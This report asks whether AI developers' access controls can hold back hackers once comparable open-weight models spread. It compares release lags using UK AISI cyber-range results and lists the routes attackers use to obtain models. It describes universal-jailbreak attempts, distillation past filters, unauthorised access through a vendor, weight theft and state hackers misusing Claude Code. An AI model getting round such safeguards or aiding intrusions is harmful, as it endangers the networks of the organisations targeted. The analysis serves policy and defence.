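# Can governance by AI developers constrain criminal and state hackers who obtain comparable models?

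## What AI developers can control, and the argument that it is not enough

Developer governance is the set of rules an AI company makes for its own models: when to release a model, who may use it, which requests it should refuse, which customers to ban, and how to guard the files that make it up. These rules became a national security issue in 2026 because frontier models, the most capable at a given date, had become good enough at hacking to alarm the companies that built them. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve the strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers. Critics responded that criminals and foreign intelligence services would soon get equally good models elsewhere.

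### What a cyber-capable model does

Many break-ins start from a flaw in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, separates two skills that are easy to confuse. Vulnerability discovery is finding the flaw, for example by reading through a program for a line that would let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development is the next step, in which the attacker works out the precise input, called an exploit, that uses the flaw to do something useful, such as crash the machine or run the attacker's own code. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about, so no patch exists.

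A full intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The intruder has to map the network, get into one machine and move on to others. Models can now work through such long sequences because their users run them inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, a memory and a plan. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple harness in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported no bug or produced a bug report and a working demonstration. Many copies ran side by side, each on a different file, and a final copy checked whether the reported bugs were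 real and interesting.

A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The change from earlier models was greatest in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete exploit by morning.

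These are the developer's own results. In an outside assessment, Epoch AI agreed about exploits and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. It was less convinced about the discovery of flaws. Partners found many more flaws with the model, but they also had far more money to spend on looking. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

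Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically to hack. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at repairing software. So a developer cannot easily build a model that is good at programming but unable to hack, and a rival who builds one with comparable programming ability will probably get comparable hacking ability too.

### Closed and open-weight models

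A company's control over such a model depends on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests and get answers back. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot see the requests, stop users from removing the model's refusals, or recall the model once copies are circulating.

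### The controls a developer has

Voluntary rules for closed models predate the events of 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. These policies combine information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices, and amount to five controls against hackers.

The bluntest control developers have is to withhold a model from release. This keeps it from every outsider, including hospitals and software makers that could have used it to find their own security flaws. It does not restrict what rival developers release.

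Vetting restores access for some of those people. Under restricted access, applicants must prove who they are and what work they do, and only those who pass get the model or its full cyber abilities. This excludes anonymous criminals and anyone else without a convincing professional identity. Vetting does less to stop people connected to an approved user. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions a group that gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

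Developers rely on refusals and filters to limit misuse by the general public. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor traffic and block the main model when they detect misuse. These safeguards apply to every user, whether or not the developer knows who they are, though some users will look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. The safeguards also block legitimate users, because a defender testing a system often makes the same requests as an attacker breaking into it.

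Monitoring can catch misuse that the filters miss. A company that keeps records can notice an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests and then close the account. This depends on the company being able to see what its customers are doing. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit its more permissive models where it keeps no data. It had the same concern about customers on third-party platforms, where it knows less about who they are and what they want the model for.

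Securing the weights is meant to stop spies, thieves and disloyal staff, who can take a model without opening an account. If this control fails, the other four fail too, because a thief can run the model on hardware where the developer has no filters or logs. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor needs only a great many answers to do this, so the developer has to rely on filters and account checks.

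### Mythos Preview and the turn to selective access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named the eleven outside organisations that would get it first. Nine were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The partners were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

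Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, and more than 99% of what it had found was still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote. A public release would have let anyone look for the same flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern in testing was the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attack chains. Anthropic wanted to create a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before it becomes widely available.

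In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie criticized how Anthropic chose which defenders to help. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure got protection first. They also objected that outsiders could not judge the decision, because Anthropic had not published the false alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

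OpenAI took a similar but broader approach. In February it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security workers fewer refusals if they prove their identity. According to the software developer Willison (2026), they do this with a photograph of a government-issued ID, and there is a separate application form for the strongest tools. On 14 April OpenAI announced that it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use them.

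OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access that were in place by May. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model for work such as malware analysis, but OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing. OpenAI meant this version to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. OpenAI was therefore mostly restricting uses of a model that the public already had.

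Anthropic adopted the same design on 9 June, a week after it had added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It released one underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the release, given that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

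A set of classifiers separates the two products. When they flag a Fable 5 request as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat all the filters, and found none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible and aimed to make them slow and costly. Later that month it suspended both models under a US government order, then restored them.

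Access has widened since. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) drew a line between steering a model directly and receiving only a finished product from it, such as a patch. The second is much less risky, because the recipient has no way to ask for an exploit, and Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security tools on that basis. On 6 October it opened the Mythos models to a far larger group through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

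| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

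An individual applies to the lowest tier with a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic still forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and can withdraw access when it sees violations. But within six months, access to a Mythos model for security work expanded from about 50 organisations to any researcher who passes an identity check.

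### The argument against relying on developers

The case that none of this is enough has four premises:

1. A developer's rules bind only those who use its models through it.
2. Comparable models will exist outside those rules within months.
3. State and criminal hackers will obtain and use them.
4. What they gain is enough to matter.

Therefore developer governance can at most delay them.

A few weeks after the Mythos announcement, Just Security wrote that "restricting release only buys time". It pointed out that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distilling them, and that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous ability has them, including Chinese open models.

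Anthropic does not dispute the conclusion. On launch day it wrote that it would not be long before such capabilities spread, possibly to actors with no commitment to safety, and Glasswing makes sense only on that assumption. The disagreement is about how long that spread will take, which attackers the delay holds back, and how people use the time. The premises are also linked, because a company whose rules bind only its own users still influences how soon comparable models appear elsewhere by guarding its weights and blocking distillation.

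The argument depends mostly on the words "within months", and the sources usually cited for them refer to different things. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's frontier red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, he forecast that other AI companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Counted from April 2026, that means between October 2026 and October 2027. His forecast was about releases by companies, which can restrict who gets access. The same article reported that OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos and would give it only to a small set of companies.

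The other usual source is a statement of 22 June 2026 by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They cited no evidence for that timeline. They wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, but they named no model and did not predict when any particular adversary would obtain a frontier model. They were writing for company boards, whom they urged to patch sooner and retire old systems.

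Press accounts went further. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to be widely available to the public within the year, a prediction that is not in the statement. It also quoted Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that China was months, perhaps weeks, from matching American frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to fears that Russia, Iran and North Korea might catch up too.

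Three claims have been treated as one here. The first is that a comparable model exists elsewhere, which tests can settle for any model that outsiders can access. The second is that a state actor active in hacking has such a model in working order. A strong model at a Chinese company makes this more likely for China's intelligence services but is little evidence that North Korea's have one, and the best evidence may well be secret. The third is that hackers are using the model in attacks, which investigators can establish only from the traces of real intrusions, often long afterwards. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence of another. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. This shows that state hackers want such tools, but not that they had a comparable one free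 of a developer's rules, because they were using Anthropic's.

Two measures of time help distinguish these claims. The release lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. The acquisition time is how long a particular actor needs to get a usable substitute, and it can be shorter or longer than the release lag. An intelligence service might steal weights, or use a domestic company's model before the company publishes it. A small criminal gang might have to wait until well after a suitable open model is released, because it lacks hardware or people who can build a harness.

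The substitute can also be weaker than the original and still do the job. According to the security company Aisle, small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased for Mythos Preview, and Schneier and Lie took this as a reason to doubt how big an advance the model was. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's lead was least clear in recognising flaws and clearest in turning them into working exploits. An attacker whose substitute can't write exploits still has to do this harder part of the work.

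## How far other models trail the restricted ones

The second premise, that comparable models will exist outside a developer's rules within months, cannot be tested without a definition of "comparable". Two models are comparable at a task if they succeed about as often when they have the same tools, budget and number of attempts. A model can match a rival at moving through an office network and still fall well short of it at writing browser exploits, so any single figure for the gap depends on which skills are counted. It also depends on whether the closed model is tested with its safeguards on or off. Government testers usually switch them off to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past them.

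### Three delays

The release lag is the easiest delay to measure, because both release dates are public. The acquisition time depends on who is trying to get the model. A third delay is the time between an actor getting a working model and using it in an attack, and often only the attacker knows how long that was.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could reach different attackers at different times. Moonshot unveiled it on 23 October 2026 and, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, promised the weights for 4 November. For those 12 days people could use the model only through Moonshot's own service. An attacker who didn't mind the company seeing the requests could use it there, but one who wanted privacy had to wait for the weights and then find somewhere to run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*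 download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At eight bits each they fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of data-centre chips, owned or rented. An attacker who already had a cluster might have been running a private copy within days of the weights' release, before others had found the hardware.

The delay before an attack varies just as much. A ransomware crew with a list of victims could use a new model the same afternoon, whereas a spy agency might save it for an important target. At the start of November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that software makers were finding and fixing flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. If a model is released after a four-month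 lag, attacks using it could begin within a week or not for a year.

### The gap in July 2026

The most detailed public measurements of the release lag come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models. AISI considered GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

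The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as taking apart a compiled program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. The institute grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

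GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put GLM-5.2's lag at 4.3 months and placed V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), which would make V4-Pro's lag a little longer than five months.

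The second part used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

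AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The institute trusted the range results less than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the knowledge to carry out the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, which a better harness could help with. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they think they slightly underestimated those models' abilities.

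GLM-5.2's closest matches were models anyone could buy, which is a larger limitation for the argument about restricted access. The July study showed how far open-weight models trailed the best publicly available models of February. AISI warned that the study did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

It also found that the open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro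 for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill if the target doesn't notice the failures. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but this hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again.

### Exploits lag further behind

Results later that month for a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, were more mixed. Moonshot released it on 16 July, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July and updated them in August. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best of those now completed the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

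Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It records how far a model gets with each flaw, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the weakness, since Anthropic's filters block the answers a distilled model would need to learn this skill.

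Exploit writing was also where Mythos Preview's lead had been clearest. Three months after its announcement, an open-weight model could occasionally take over a small, weakly defended network, but it could not write exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

By the autumn an open-weight model could write some working exploits. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but ExploitBench also starts from a known flaw. The two tests use different browsers and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the gap in exploit writing began to close within months.

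Epoch AI has tried to combine scattered results like these into a single scale, the Cyber ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model with 160 points. That put it between GPT-5.4, from March, with 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 with 162 and Mythos Preview with 165. GLM-5.3 was therefore about where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier, the same lag that Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, which may be partly because the newsletter counted back from October, while AISI measures from one model's release to the other's. Some scores on the index also come from only a few tests.

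### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

The first direct comparison between an open-weight model and a restricted Mythos model came on 8 December, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then the institute had built three ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes their design and the results:

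| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with real-time antivirus; the model starts inside and must complete 23 steps | 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 on average | 2 of 10 attempts; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | The same kind of network with patched machines; the model starts outside, with only a vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 attempts | No success; step 21 of 23 at best |
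| Zero Energy | A hardened network with no planted way in | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

Both models ran in the same harness, with a standard set of hacking tools and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's customers get it. Kimi refused nothing. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking* that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also pays for failed attempts, and if those cost about the same, three successes in ten attempts on Doing Life work out at around $140 each, which is still very little for control of a company's network.

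Ten attempts are too few to establish which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. Twelve failures in a row on Zero Energy are firmer evidence of a limit, although a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all twelve attempts about 7% of the time. AISI said it could not rule out modest differences between the models.

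It also listed ways the ranges are easier than a real network. Nobody was defending them, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had planted an attack path in both Doing Life ranges. None of the ranges included cloud services, which most companies use.

AISI did not test exploit development, which is probably the most important omission for the argument about restricted access. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot, in its launch post, described measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reducing it before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore match Mythos 5 at breaking into a network with known tools but be well behind it at creating new ones. It is uncertain how long that gap would last, because anyone with the weights can try to train the skill back in.

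### Seven months for an open-weight model, weeks for a rival

These are the dates from the announcement of Mythos Preview to AISI's comparison in December:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners only | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI publishes its test of GPT-5.5 | 23 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to its partners | 63 |
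| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 100 |
| 23 October | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3.1 Pro | 199 |
| 4 November | Moonshot's promised date for the weights | 211 |
| 8 December | AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is comparable to Mythos 5 | 245 |

The lag behind Mythos 5 was 136 days (about four and a half months) counting to the day Moonshot opened its service, as AISI appears to have done, or 148 days (nearly five months) counting to the promised release date for the weights. Both figures are within the 4 to 7 months that AISI had estimated in July. Open-weight models had now made the spring's big jump too, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

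The lag was six and a half to seven months if counted from Mythos Preview, the model that began the policy of withholding. This figure is less certain because AISI did not compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview on the new ranges. But Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so a model that matches Mythos 5 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview too. Mythos Preview also improved between April and May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May, up from three in April. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

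A rival closed model needed far less time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, against Mythos Preview's three, in a test AISI published on 30 April. On expert-level tasks it scored 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. With so few runs, the two models were indistinguishable. AISI published the test only 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. Logan Graham of Anthropic had forecast that other companies would need six to 18 months. His forecast was much too long for closed rivals, but the open-weight equivalent arrived near the early end of his range.

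GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's ability to decide alone who could have this level of skill, but the skill remained under developer governance because OpenAI had its own filters, identity checks and power to close accounts. Kimi K3.1 Pro put the skill outside that governance. In 2026, one company kept the ability to itself for a few weeks. Closed developers together kept it behind their safeguards for about seven months in the case of attacks on simulated networks, and possibly longer in the case of writing exploits.

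### The frontier moves too

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved a range that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to solve, which put both well behind the OpenAI models. A week later, AISI announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, had caught up with Mythos 5.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The test network follows many recommended practices for defending a company and, unlike earlier ranges, has no planted weakness. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6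 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error left the range slightly less secure than its designers intended, which gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded while its successors did in every completed run.

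A second tester, Irregular, reported a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It used a different test, FrontierCyber, in which models try to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier.

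A constant lag has two consequences, and each side of the debate tends to stress one of them. If F(t) is the ability of the best closed model at time t and L is the lag in months, the best open-weight model has ability F(t − L). Any ability that closed models reach today becomes openly available L months later, so restricting a particular ability works only for a while. But the best closed model is always ahead by F(t) − F(t − L), the progress of the last L months. That lead lasts as long as progress continues, and it widens if progress speeds up, even though the lag in months stays the same.

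In Epoch AI's October figures, the best open-weight model scored 160 points. That was above the best closed score in March, 157, but 11 points below the 171 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared in October. Critics who said that the spring's restricted abilities would soon be available to anyone were largely right, as were developers who said that their newest models remained well ahead.

Which of these matters more depends on the target. OpenAI's large lead in hacking over Kimi K3.1 Pro does not protect a small firm with a network like the one in Doing Life, because Kimi K3.1 Pro can already break in some of the time. The closed models' lead still helped protect an organisation as well defended as Zero Energy in December 2026, since no open-weight model had been shown to get through such defences. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra, which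 OpenAI launched in mid-November, should appear between March and June 2027. The NCSC likewise expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

The lag also depends on which ability one measures, and a general ranking can badly understate the gap in hacking. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. Franzen reported that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In hacking, however, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro never solved it.

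### Whether the ability is in the model

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that hacking ability is a property of the model, the harness and the test procedure together, rather than of the model alone, as assumed so far. If this is right, the release lag measures only part of what an attacker needs, and a developer who restricts a model controls only one part of the danger.

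Their experiment used an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, running on an ordinary laptop. The target was a C program of about 550 lines in which the researchers had planted nine flaws, each of a different type. They also added some harmless code that looked dangerous, to expose tools that only search for suspicious words.

The full harness worked in two phases. In the first, several copies of the model, each with its own role, read the source code with the help of hand-written search patterns that flagged typical mistakes. In the second, the harness ran the program on many odd inputs to see which ones broke it, a technique called fuzzing. Many of those inputs came from a collection the researchers had prepared by hand, and the model produced variations on them. A tool called AddressSanitizer detected any memory errors.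 The full harness found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

The researchers then removed the search patterns, the prepared inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels, while keeping the model and the target the same. The model pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine flaws and correctly named the type of flaw for only one. By the stricter standard of a confirmed crash caused by a planted flaw, its score fell from nine out of nine to zero. Some of its attempts contained unfinished commands or placeholder text.

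Riegler and colleagues conclude that a test that attributed all nine flaws to the model would credit it with work that conventional tools did. The search patterns and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the flaws, and another component had already found the only one credited to the model.

This is convincing as a warning about how to read test scores, but much weaker as evidence that a good harness can make a poor model dangerous. The researchers revised the harness through five versions against the same nine flaws, so the final version contained much of what they knew about the answers. An attacker facing unfamiliar software would not have that knowledge. Riegler and colleagues accept that results from one small planted target do not generalise, and they present the experiment as a case study. They base their claim on the gap between the two scores. They also did not vary the size of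 the model, so they cannot say whether a larger one would have found the flaws without help.

AgentFlow, a 2026 project by Liu and colleagues, is better evidence for the danger. It optimises the harness by writing it as a small program that specifies which agents exist and how they pass work to one another, then having a second process propose changes. On a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, the same model scored from 20% to 80% depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. Liu and colleagues then used the method with an open-weight model to attack a widely used web browser and found ten zero-days, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, the sealed-off area in which a browser runs untrusted code.

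This happened on real software, with a model that nobody could withdraw. It took a week on a cluster of 192 graphics processors, or about 32,000 processor-hours. A state or a rich criminal group could afford that, but most amateurs could not.

Riegler and colleagues argue more broadly that a company's tests of its own model show only the minimum the model can do. The tests use the company's own prompts, tools and budget, and somebody with a better harness may get more out of the model. The same applies to AISI's measurements. An attacker with a harness better suited to Kimi K3.1 Pro could do better than three in ten, and the effective lag would then be shorter than the official one. Riegler and colleagues admit that this uncertainty is also the best argument for restricting access, because a company that can't tell how far others might push its model has a good reason to keep it from them.

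The paper accepts that restrictions still give defenders time to deal with particular exploits against particular products, but argues that this is less true of the general level of ability, which had already spread. Its strongest evidence is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. But GPT-5.5 was another developer's closed model with its own restrictions, so the match does not show that attackers had the ability in April.

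Another objection is that, if Riegler and colleagues' small model could do nothing without months of expert work on the harness, most attackers who can't use a frontier model couldn't make a small one work either. They accept this for the typical attacker, but answer that policy is mainly concerned with states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a good harness once somebody publishes it. Their answer seems right for states, but for criminals it depends on how quickly good harnesses circulate, which their experiment did not examine.

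Riegler and colleagues agree that attackers will not comply with any duty to assess their harnesses. They want such a duty for those who publish or rely on capability figures, and they still consider restrictions on models necessary.

Their experiment did not compare models of different strength, a gap that AISI's results on Zero Energy partly fill. The success rate there rose from zero with one OpenAI model to 100% of completed runs with the next. Constantin reported that the Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. A model that can make its own tools depends less on the person who builds its harness. When open-weight models reach that level, the lack of expertise that now holds back the typical attacker will matter less.

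## How states and criminals obtain a capable model

By the end of 2026, an open-weight model had matched one that Anthropic restricts, at least at breaking into simulated networks. Whether a spy agency or ransomware gang can get such a model depends partly on whether it needs the weights or could use a copy hosted by a company that may cut off its access.

Attackers have six main routes to one or the other:

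| Route | What the attacker gets | What it takes | Who can manage it | What the restricted model's developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download open weights | Weights | A cluster of chips, owned or rented | States and organised criminals; amateurs with smaller models | Nothing |
| Buy a resold or stolen account | Access | A little money | Almost anyone | Narrow it |
| Enter through a vendor or partner | Access, perhaps with fewer safeguards | An insider or a careless supplier | Spies, and some lucky outsiders | Narrow it |
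| Distil a foreign model | Weights of an imperfect copy | Many accounts, a good model to start from, chips, engineers | AI companies and state laboratories | Narrow it |
| Steal the weights | Weights of the original | An insider or a skilled intrusion, then a cluster | Mainly well-funded states | Narrow it, at rising cost |
| Build a model at home | Weights | Huge budgets, many chips, rare talent | At the frontier, the United States and China | Nothing |

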